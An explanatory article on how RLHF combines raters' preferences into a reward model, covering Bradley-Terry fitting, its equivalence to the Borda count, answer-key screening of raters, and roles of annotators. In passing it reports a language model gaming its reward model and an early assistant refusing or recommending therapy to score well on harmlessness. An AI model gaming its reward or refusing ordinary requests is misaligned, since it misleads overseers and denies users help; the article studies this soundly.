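# Combining many people's feedback into a reward model: voting rules, strategic raters, unequal participation and legitimacy

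## How raters' choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The developer shows raters (also called annotators or labelers) two answers to the same request and records which one each rater prefers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

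RLHF is appealing because nobody has to define a good answer in advance. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. But raters disagree, and a reward model gives each answer only one score. Fitting the model to the raters' choices therefore combines their opinions using a rule that they never saw and that the developer may never have thought of as a rule.

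### From one prompt to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook Lambert still updates, describes the standard three-step method in detail. First, the developer trains the language model to answer questions, because a model trained only on internet text just continues the text it is given. Second, raters compare answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Third, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

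Lambert illustrates tone with a request from someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm answer opens with sympathy, then suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to concentrate on. Neither answer is wrong, but a rater has to pick one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it (an early Anthropic project used an eight-step scale), but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

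What goes into the dataset is a triple: the request, the answer that won and the answer that lost. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, which outputs a single number instead of text. To get from triples to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

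P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probability unchanged.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices least surprising. For each triple, the developer computes the logistic loss,

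loss = log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

which is small when the winner already has the higher score and large when the model has the pair the wrong way round. The training procedure then nudges the scores to bring the total down.

Suppose that 100 raters see the two answers about the presentation, and 70 choose the warm one. With a score gap of zero, the average loss is 0.693. A gap of 2 in favour of the warm answer raises the loss to 0.727, because it implies that 88% of raters would choose that answer, and the 30 who chose the other one then add much more to the loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which makes the predicted probability exactly 0.7. A 90:10 split would have given a gap of about 2.2. More generally, minimising this loss pulls the model's win probabilities towards the win rates in the data, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion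 Models* (2025) explains.

In practice, developers rarely ask 100 people to compare the same pair of answers. They train the reward model on many pairs, often with very few raters on each, so it has to learn from thousands of loosely similar cases that raters tend to prefer warm answers to blunt ones. The model then applies that pattern to requests no rater has seen and, after the product is released, to users who rated nothing.

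### Training against the score

In the last step the language model writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Left to run freely this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score hard enough will find answers that score well without being any good. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the usual form, training maximises

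average score − (1/β) × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The developer chooses β. A large value means a weak penalty.

The penalty also strongly affects how the raters' disagreement shows up in the trained model. In the ideal solution given by Halpern and colleagues, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the answer's probability under the starting model times e^(β × score). If the starting model gave the warm and the blunt answer equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the warm answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. It does so 84% of the time with β at 2 and 98.6% with β at 5. Depending on β, which the raters don't choose, the same 70–30 split among raters and the same score gap can thus produce a model that mirrors the split or one that almost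 never gives the answer that 30 people wanted.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It solves the same mathematical problem with fewer parts, so it does not remove the disagreement among raters either.

### When disagreement is not noise

The usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model is that each answer has one true score, which raters perceive with random error. On this view, raters are interchangeable, and the 30 who picked the blunt answer misjudged it.

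That belief is sensible for some comparisons. If two summaries of an article differ in accuracy, one really is better, and a rater who picks the other has probably missed something. Ratings also contain plenty of ordinary noise. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers he was once asked to choose between, which were so similar in content that the choice could hardly have meant much. Raters' preferences may also shift over a long labelling session, and the opening words of an answer can sway them too much. More raters help with errors like these because the errors tend to cancel.

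If the 30 people who chose the blunt answer like being told things straight, they would choose it again tomorrow, and their choices would not cancel out as random errors do. Asking ten thousand more raters would measure the size of this minority more precisely but would not shrink it. The reward gap of 0.85 would then reflect who was in the pool rather than how good the warm answer is, and a pool with more people who like directness would have produced a different number. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model in this situation is a way of combining preferences and no longer pure estimation. Many developers go further and replace each split with the majority's choice before fitting anything, which removes the 30 people's choices from the data.

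Whether the developer can tell which situation it is in depends on what data it kept. Suppose there are two populations of 100 raters. In the first, every rater picks the warm answer 70% of the time. In the second, 70 raters always pick it and 30 never do. If the developer pools the labels, merging all the comparisons into one dataset with no record of who made each one, the two populations can look exactly the same: 70 wins, 30 losses and a reward gap of 0.85. More pooled data of this kind would not help the developer tell them apart.

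Recording which rater gave each label can help distinguish random variation in raters' choices from stable disagreement between raters. Suppose labels split 70/30 between two responses, one blunter than the other. If every rater chooses randomly with those probabilities, only 58% will repeat their answer when asked the same question twice (0.7² + 0.3²). If each rater has a fixed preference, everyone will repeat their answer. Developers seldom want to pay for the same question twice, but they can check whether the raters who preferred the blunter response also preferred bluntness on other requests. If they did, the comparison is a contested item, one on which raters split because they want different things. The standard triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response doesn't include the rater's identity, so a developer who wants to run this check has to plan for it before collecting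 the data.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individuals' preferences become a collective decision, addresses what to do when raters are really split. The field grew out of the study of elections, and its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which show that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable-sounding demand of fairness at once. It applies fairly directly to RLHF if raters are treated as voters, answers as candidates, and fitting the reward model as counting the votes. Under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks answers just as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. The analogy is imperfect because an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers, nearly all of which no one will ever vote on. Also, people live with the behaviour of the trained model, which depends on the drift penalty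 as well as the reward model.

### Where human judgments enter training in 2026

Developers have changed much of the 2022 method, in which human raters judged every comparison. For mathematics and much programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct, and developers train on the result instead of on anyone's preference. Preference training now mostly covers tone, style and other qualities that are hard to define, which are probably also the ones people disagree about most.

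Paid workers still compare model responses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with those models in September 2026, states that the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference data is slow and expensive to buy. A contract of about $500,000, which Lambert considers small, might run for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away a fair part of the early batches.

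OpenAI also has hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate and critique the replies, according to leaked documents described by Cox (2026) in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. Among other things, they train the chatbot to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. The reviewers do not see usernames, but according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who opt in, and Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

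Users are raters too. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. Depending on the product, the company may train on those clicks or only use them to compare versions of its model.

In two other arrangements, people are less directly involved and an AI model does the judging. One uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular request. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has ten items, some of them hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and some looser principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail. An AI judge marks each answer against the list, and the marks become the reward. A human expert can write the criteria, but in the recipes Lambert quotes, they are drafted by a language model prompted to act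 as "an expert rubric writer".

The other arrangement is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write general principles, and an AI judge compares two answers against one or more of them and picks the one that fits better. Its picks go into the dataset in place of a rater's. Anthropic says its later training still aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave.

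AI judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than people. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is consistent but biased. Several studies have found that AI judges rate writing in their own style more highly, and such a bias affects every label they produce. Some researchers get the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. In academic tests, AI preference data performs about as well as human data, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't think AI data can replace it.

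Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the preference data still comes from human raters. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and Anthropic's document mentions both human preference selection and synthetic data without giving proportions. There is good evidence that people still do this work at the largest laboratories, but it doesn't show that they supply most of the labels. It would be surprising if they did, because human labels cost at least a hundred times as much as AI labels.

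People's preferences still conflict when an AI judge makes the comparisons. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that even with human raters, project managers and clients often decide which values come first. With a constitution, whoever writes the principles makes that decision, including which principle gives way when two conflict. A judge working from a principle that favours warmth would pick the warm answer about the presentation nearly every time, so the 30 people who wanted the blunt one would not show up in that dataset even as a minority.

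## What a rater's judgment counts as: the designer's view, evidence or a vote

Whether it matters that those 30 people disappeared from the data depends on why the developer wanted judgments. If a company has already decided that its assistant should be warm and hired raters only to apply that decision, the 30 applied it incorrectly. If it wanted to learn what its users like, it has discarded some of the evidence. If it promised people a say in how the assistant talks, it has broken that promise.

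Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely make clear which one they mean, and that the role should determine most of the practical details: whom to hire, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their work.

### The three roles

Under extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge tens of thousands of answers. A rater should pick the answer the designers would have picked. If the designers disagree with a label, they have no reason to keep it.

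On the evidence view, raters know something the designers don't, so designers who disagree with them have to consider that they themselves may be wrong. The question may be one of plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members would take offence at a remark. Raters need relevant knowledge to judge facts. To learn a community's views, the developer can look for people who are good at judging what its members think, or assemble a pool that resembles the community and let everyone answer for themselves, as in an opinion poll.

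If raters have authority, their judgments bind the designers because of who made them. The designers may think the raters chose badly and still have a reason to comply, like the losing side after an election. Coyne accepts that one person paid to compare answers has no such authority. He thinks a group might have it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company had agreed to follow its decisions, though whether that would be enough is disputed.

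Part of this distinction is older. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separated "prescriptive" labelling, in which annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, from "descriptive" labelling, in which they give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. Prescriptive labelling is close to extension, and descriptive labelling is close to evidence about a community. Coyne added authority, which matters because a survey doesn't commit anyone to act on the result.

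The table sets out the designs he recommends.

| Role | Who should rate | What to ask | How to check quality | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Does this fit company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | Majority label; splits are noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this correct? | See whether raters agree with one another | Majority label is usually enough |
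| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who know the community well | Would people here find this offensive? | Avoid both of those checks | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both of those checks | Needs an argument about fairness; majority rule is the usual starting point |

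Majority labels make sense for facts because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of eleven raters is right about 92% of the time. But when the developer wants to measure a community's views, the split is what matters, and replacing 70–30 with a single winner loses that information.

### What an answer key does to the pool

Developers commonly check raters against an answer key. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual routine, in which researchers carefully label a small set of examples, mix these "golden" examples into everyone's work, and score each rater on how often they match. Raters then have a reason to change their answers to match the researchers' more often.

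That is what the developer wants under extension, but it defeats the purpose under authority, because the raters' votes count only if they are free to differ from the company. Raters who differ from the key are removed, and the rest learn to agree with it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers when hiring raters for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Suppose a company applies that cutoff to an answer key of 20 comparisons. Six of them are between a warm response and a blunt one, and the designers prefer the warm one. A rater who prefers bluntness but agrees with the designers about everything else scores 14 out of 20, or 70%, and isn't hired. If applicants were split 70–30 in favor of warmth, the raters hired would all prefer warmth.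 If the key had only five such comparisons, the same rater would score 75% and be hired, so whoever writes the key also decides, perhaps without noticing, which minority views are represented among the raters.

High agreement between raters can also mislead. Röttger and colleagues split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 74% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. Detailed guidelines helped people apply the same rule, but they didn't bring the second group to a shared view of hate speech, so a developer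 would be wrong to treat the 94% as public consensus.

Treating raters' judgments as an extension of the designers' also has a problem, because designers disagree with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports figures from early projects. In one, researchers choosing the best of four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise text in 2020, then worked much more closely with their raters and raised agreement between raters and researchers to 77%. The researchers on that project agreed with one another 73% of the time. The raters were therefore matching the researchers about as well as anyone could, and they had no way to settle the remaining disagreement among the researchers.

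### A wrong dose, a joke and a political question

Suppose 100 people compare two answers about how much of a medicine to give a child. Seventy choose the better-written answer, which has the dose wrong. The other 30, including all the pharmacists, choose the correct one. The developer needs evidence about a fact, and the majority's choice is very weak evidence here. Condorcet's theorem implies that when raters judge independently and each is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each has a 30% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time. The developer needs more pharmacists among the raters. Treating raters as an extension of the designers' judgment would work only if the designers knew the right dose, and treating their judgments as votes would not help because a vote can't change which dose is safe.

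*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that people rating DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a source supported an answer. Sparrow displayed web excerpts next to its claims, partly so that raters could check them.

Now suppose the same 100 people read a joke about a religious group, and 30 find it offensive. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so the useful finding is that 30% were offended, which a majority label would hide. But the developer also has to say which community it means. If the 30 include nearly everyone in the sample who belongs to the religion, most believers would call the joke offensive while most of the country would not. Coyne separates a representative pool, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which covers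 a wide range of people. He argues that diversity matters more when judging whether something does harm, because outsiders often can't foresee how it will hurt others. With either kind of pool, someone still has to decide how many offended people are too many, and evidence can't settle that.

In the last case, a user asks which side is right about abortion, and raters choose between an answer that argues for one side and an answer that lays out both. Coyne thinks raters' judgments shouldn't be treated as evidence where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard could settle the matter. Either the company or someone with authority must then decide, and for political controversies he favours someone with authority, because the decision affects the whole community.

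Coyne's own example is less clear-cut. He asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that there is a fact about who won, but would still let the public decide whether the model should answer, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative panel could reasonably decide how much a model should say about politics, but if it voted for silence about a settled result, it would withhold a fact from everyone who asked. Coyne says little about the limits of such a panel's power, except that its discretion need not be unlimited.

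So the choice of role depends mainly on what kind of standard lies behind the question. Where that leaves more than one role open, Coyne considers who has a stake. Companies have a legitimate interest in the tone of their products, which favours the extension role for matters of style. By this reasoning, the people who wanted a blunt answer about their presentation can't complain of being outvoted, because the tone is the company's decision, although a sensible company would still want to know what its customers like. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developer, who can't claim to have only deferred to the raters. Demands for democratic control favour the authority role, especially for decisions with large effects.

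Coyne doesn't rank these considerations, and they can conflict. Before applying the test, someone also has to judge what kind of question is at issue. How an assistant should speak to a user who mentions their faith could be seen as a question of style, community standards or politics. At present the company makes that judgment, which gives it a good deal of power even over questions it then hands to others.

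### How published projects mix the roles

Evidence and authority can go together, as when people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because the selection was fair. Extension and evidence usually compete, except where the designers want to follow the evidence. For example, a company that wants its model to match medical opinion should hire doctors, even if they think nothing like its staff. In Coyne's view, extension and authority can't be combined at all, because screening raters for agreement removes the independence that would give their votes any authority.

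Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, quoting the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But that statement is one item in a list that begins with the raters' own preferences and goes on to include OpenAI's customers, whose requests supplied most of the prompts. Better support for Coyne's reading is that the researchers freely changed the standard, when raters with any authority would have had a say in it. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting training data, and to do the reverse for the final evaluation.

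The screening may have mattered less than it appears to. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters.

Coyne objects that InstructGPT's instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. One rater might apply what she took to be OpenAI's policy, while another used his own conscience and a third guessed at public opinion. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains why raters so often disagree. The full instructions did define each word with examples and explain when to prefer an answer that was much more helpful but slightly less truthful, and all 19 raters who answered a survey said the instructions were clear. But in borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which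 answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That is a matter of personal taste, and the project had selected raters for agreeing with the company. Raters can find such instructions clear and still apply different standards. The hate speech experiment fits Coyne's suspicion, because people given only a definition fell back on their own views. But it involved a different task, and Coyne himself calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

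Anthropic's 2022 project is his main example of evidence. Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose their regular raters for the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement with the researchers. They later measured that agreement at about 63% and called it poor, which is odd if the aim was to get the raters' independent judgment.

Coyne notes that Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgment into theirs. He calls this self-defeat, meaning that one part of a design undermines the purpose of another. The written guidance went further by giving raters sample answers with verdicts attached and telling them never to reward an answer that invented the price of a flight. The rule about flights reflected a fact about the model, which had no access to flight prices, but the guidance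 that the assistant should always be polite and friendly reflected the company's taste.

His other classifications are easier to dispute. He puts Sparrow under evidence because a rule such as "Do not offer financial advice" seems to have a right answer in each case. But the raters were applying the researchers' rules, which is prescriptive labelling in Röttger and colleagues' sense, so extension describes Sparrow at least as well. His example of authority is the "jury learning" of Gordon and colleagues (2022), in which a practitioner chooses which groups of raters decide a model's output, and in what proportions. A jury chosen this way may not be random or representative, so it may not meet Coyne's own conditions.

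Coyne is most worried about what he calls misattribution, where a company says raters have one role in its process but gives them another. It might announce that a representative panel of users decided how its model discusses abortion, after dropping the panellists who failed a check against its answer key. The panel would then seem partly to blame for the result, although the company had kept most of the control.

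### Splitting the work by dimension

Coyne argues that developers should divide annotation into dimensions rather than look for a single role for it. Each dimension should have its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining answers. For example, pharmacists would judge doses, a representative sample would judge offensiveness, and raters trained in the company's style would judge tone. Even helpfulness would need to be divided, because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length.

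Developers have done some of this. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. DeepMind trained one reward model on which answer raters preferred and another on whether an answer broke a rule. Neither company assigned the dimensions different roles, which is the new part of the proposal. The proposal would cost more because every dimension needs its own labels and some need experts.

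A more serious worry is that the dimensions can't be cleanly separated. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness data and tested it on harmlessness data, it did significantly worse than chance, meaning that it tended to favour the more harmful answer. Training only on harmlessness produced the opposite failure. Early versions of their assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, since a refusal or a referral was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. The researchers wanted an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. Such an answer is good because it is both helpful and harmless, and neither dataset trained the model to write it. This was partly because Anthropic's raters picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of what a good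 reply would look like.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found a problem with splitting that better data collection wouldn't remove. They wrote simple rules for four settings, including school meals and dogs in apartment buildings, and had 20 people judge each of 2,000 items per setting. Some participants only reported whether features such as high sugar content were present, and the researchers counted a violation if any forbidden feature was. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The feature reports produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 in the other two settings. Explaining the context to the people reporting features didn't close the gap. People are apparently more lenient when they judge whether something breaks a rule than when they report the features the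 rule forbids.

OpenAI's researchers had made a similar substitution when evaluating InstructGPT. They stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required guessing how customers would use it, and asked about specific features such as violent content instead. A model trained on a tally of these features could end up stricter than the people who supplied the labels. This is a good reason not to split harm into factual questions and combine the answers by formula. It is less of a problem for Coyne, who can ask one pool the whole question of offensiveness and another the whole question of dosage.

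However the developer splits the work, it has to combine the results. When Sparrow chose among several candidate answers, it multiplied a preference score by the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the answer kept each rule. If an answer has a 10% chance of keeping one rule and a 100% chance of keeping all the others, the multiplier is 0.1^(1/5), or 0.63, with five rules and 0.1^(1/20), or 0.89, with twenty. Adding fifteen rules that the answer doesn't break therefore makes the penalty for the same breach much smaller, and a designer could easily add them without meaning to change how much any rule counts.

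Coyne replies that a single reward model contains a hidden weighting of this kind anyway, and that the weights must also be settled by extension, evidence or authority. He is right that splitting doesn't create the problem, and it at least makes the weights visible. But someone still has to choose which of those roles settles them. Anthropic's raters judged help and harm separately and never said how to trade one off against the other. The researchers addressed the assistant's habit of recommending therapy by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts in its training.

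## The voting rule inside reward-model training

Splitting judgments by dimension reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Raters in one pool who are asked only about tone will still disagree, and training a reward model on their choices still combines many rankings into one. Under idealised conditions, the training does this using the Borda count, so we can work out when the majority's favourite loses, what else can change the winner, and what the developer could do differently.

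### Six raters against four

Ten raters rank three answers, rather than two, to the user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. Answer A is warm throughout, B has one kind sentence followed by practical advice, and C is blunt. Six raters like warmth and rank A over B over C. The other four dislike being soothed at length and rank B over C over A.

If every rater compares every pair, A beats both B and C by six to four, and B beats C by ten to zero. A is the majority winner because more than half the raters prefer it to each alternative.

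Jean-Charles de Borda's method gives an answer one point for each rival that a rater ranks below it. A gets two points from each of the six raters and none from the other four, which makes 12. B gets one point from each of the six and two from each of the four, which makes 14. C gets 4. Dividing by 20, the highest possible total, gives Borda scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. These are also the answers' average win rates against their rivals. B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

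A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same comparisons ranks the answers in the same order. With C's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The table compares the win rates implied by those scores with the actual win rates.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
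| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model's predictions are wrong for every pair, and it predicts the wrong winner between A and B. But its predictions for A average 60%, which is exactly A's real average. The same is true of B (58% and 82% average 70%) and C.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies B's small lead in the scores. If the starting model gave the three answers equally often, training with β at 5 would make it give B 82% of the time and A 18%.

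### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The match between predicted and real averages is the key to a short proof. Take one request and a fixed list of possible answers. Assume that the developer compares every pair equally often, has unlimited labels, and can give each answer any score without affecting the others. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, and σ(d) for the Bradley-Terry probability at a score gap of d. The average loss on one pair is

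−P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log(1 − σ(d)), where d = r(y) − r(z).

As r(y) rises, this loss changes at the rate σ(d) − P(y, z), which is the predicted win rate minus the real one. At the best-fitting scores, these rates must sum to zero over all of y's rivals, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving r(y) a little. So y's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate.

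To compare two answers, it helps if both face the same opponents. Count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, worth half a win. This adds the same amount to every answer's total, and the model's prediction for it is also one half. An answer with score t then has a predicted average win rate of

f(t) = the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, itself included.

Every term in that average rises with t, so f does too. Since f(r(y)) equals y's Borda score, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards to keep training stable. The averages then no longer match exactly, but the order stays the same.

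According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo showed the equality of averages in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that the contestants followed the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's ranking in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved it for RLHF and gave an example much like the one above, in which an answer that 60% of raters prefer to each of the others still comes second.

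If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, Borda's method and majority voting produce the same ranking, because an answer that beats another head to head also does better against every third answer. The two methods can differ only when raters disagree in a way the model doesn't describe. In the example, A beats B but does worse than B against C, because the four raters who dislike A rank it below C, the blunt answer.

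Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the "voters" can also be criteria, or anything else that influences a choice but doesn't appear in the reward model's input. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without including in the input which criterion applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and one trained on the mixture in 25%.

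That experiment shows that pooling two criteria produces a compromise nobody specified, but many other rules would also have produced a result between the two. A toy problem in the same paper gives better evidence for Borda in particular, because the Borda scores could be calculated exactly and the learned scores followed them closely.

### Taking the majority's choice first

If the developer replaces each split with the majority's choice before training, the ten labels on A and B become a single win for A. A now has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A gets the top score.

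The Copeland rule ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model trained on majority labels follows this rule. This is a special case of the Borda result, because majority labels make every win rate 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score is then the share of its rivals that it beats. A majority winner, if there is one, beats all its rivals and so ranks first.

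This small change in data preparation, which a developer might make only to clean up noise, therefore replaces one voting rule with another. It also throws away the margins. A's lead over B was six to four and B's over C was ten to nil, but with majority labels and a penalty on large scores, the two reward gaps come out equal. (Without a penalty there is no best fit, because the labels never contradict one another and the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. In practice the developer stops training at some point.)

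It isn't obvious that A should win. Most raters prefer it to every other answer, which is a good argument for it in an election, but four of the ten rank it last, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's method as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower majority support. The traditional complaint is that this rewards blandness, since an answer everybody finds tolerable will beat a distinctive one that many people love and many hate.

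Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also doubt that following the majority is always desirable. With two groups of raters, a majority rule switches completely from one group's view to the other's when the first group's share drops below half. A developer might prefer a gradual change.

B seems a reasonable choice for an assistant that gives everyone the same answer. The case for B would be stronger if the four raters hated A and the six only slightly preferred A to B, but the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is.

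The pooled labels also limit which other rules the developer could adopt later. Suppose one rater ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B. Every pair is split one to one. The same would be true if they ranked A over B over C and C over B over A. Counting first places would give a tie between B and C in the first case and between A and C in the second, but a developer with only the pooled comparisons can't tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by position in each rater's ranking, only Borda's can work with pooled comparisons. Copeland's rule also works with pooled data because it needs only the majority on each pair. To use most other rules, the developer must record which rater made each comparison.

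### Near-duplicate answers

The calculation so far used equal numbers of comparisons for A, B and C. In practice, the developer samples candidate answers from a language model, which may write one kind of answer far more often than another. An answer's Borda score is its win rate against a randomly drawn opponent, so the score depends on which opponents are common.

Let c be the share of sampled answers that are blunt, like C, and suppose that A and B are equally common among the rest. Counting self-comparisons as ties, the scores are

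A: 0.5 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.6 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.6c

B: 0.4 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.5 × (1 − c)/2 + 1.0c

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 0.5c − 0.1, so B leads only if blunt answers make up more than 20% of the sample. If they make up 10%, A leads by 0.555 to 0.505. If the language model produces more rewordings of the blunt answer, raising the share of blunt answers to 30%, B leads by 0.615 to 0.565. The leader changes even though no rater has changed their mind and C cannot win in either case.

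Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem arises naturally with language models, because they tend to produce many versions of a few basic answers. Two drafts may differ only in their wording or in the order of their points. The developer can easily delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle. The number of paraphrases mostly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the drafts, and has little to do with what people want.

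*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) turned this worry into a formal requirement, which standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet. If the developer adds a new answer very close to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the existing answers should barely change.

Their repair treats possible answers as points in a space, where similar answers lie close together. Each sampled answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. The developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both answers. If three paraphrases replace one answer, they roughly divide its weight between them, so together they count about as much as it did. The fitted rewards now match weighted average win rates, so this is still Borda's method, but opponents count by their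 share of the space instead of by how often they appeared. The researchers proved that the weighted method passes their test as long as raters' preferences change smoothly from one answer to its neighbours. When they trained neural networks both ways, near-duplicates affected the standard version significantly more.

The weights make the result less dependent on accidents of sampling, but someone has to decide what the space of answers looks like and how to measure distance in it, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, if the warm, mixed and blunt regions each cover a third of the space, B wins however many paraphrases there are. If the blunt region covers only 10%, A wins. There is no neutral fact about how much of the space is blunt, so the developer has to decide. This is better than leaving the result to accidents of sampling, if only because other people can examine and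 dispute the decision.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher. This happens when each answer's score can be set independently. A rater who prefers y to z also prefers y to everything they rank below z, so if all raters prefer y to z, y has the higher Borda score.

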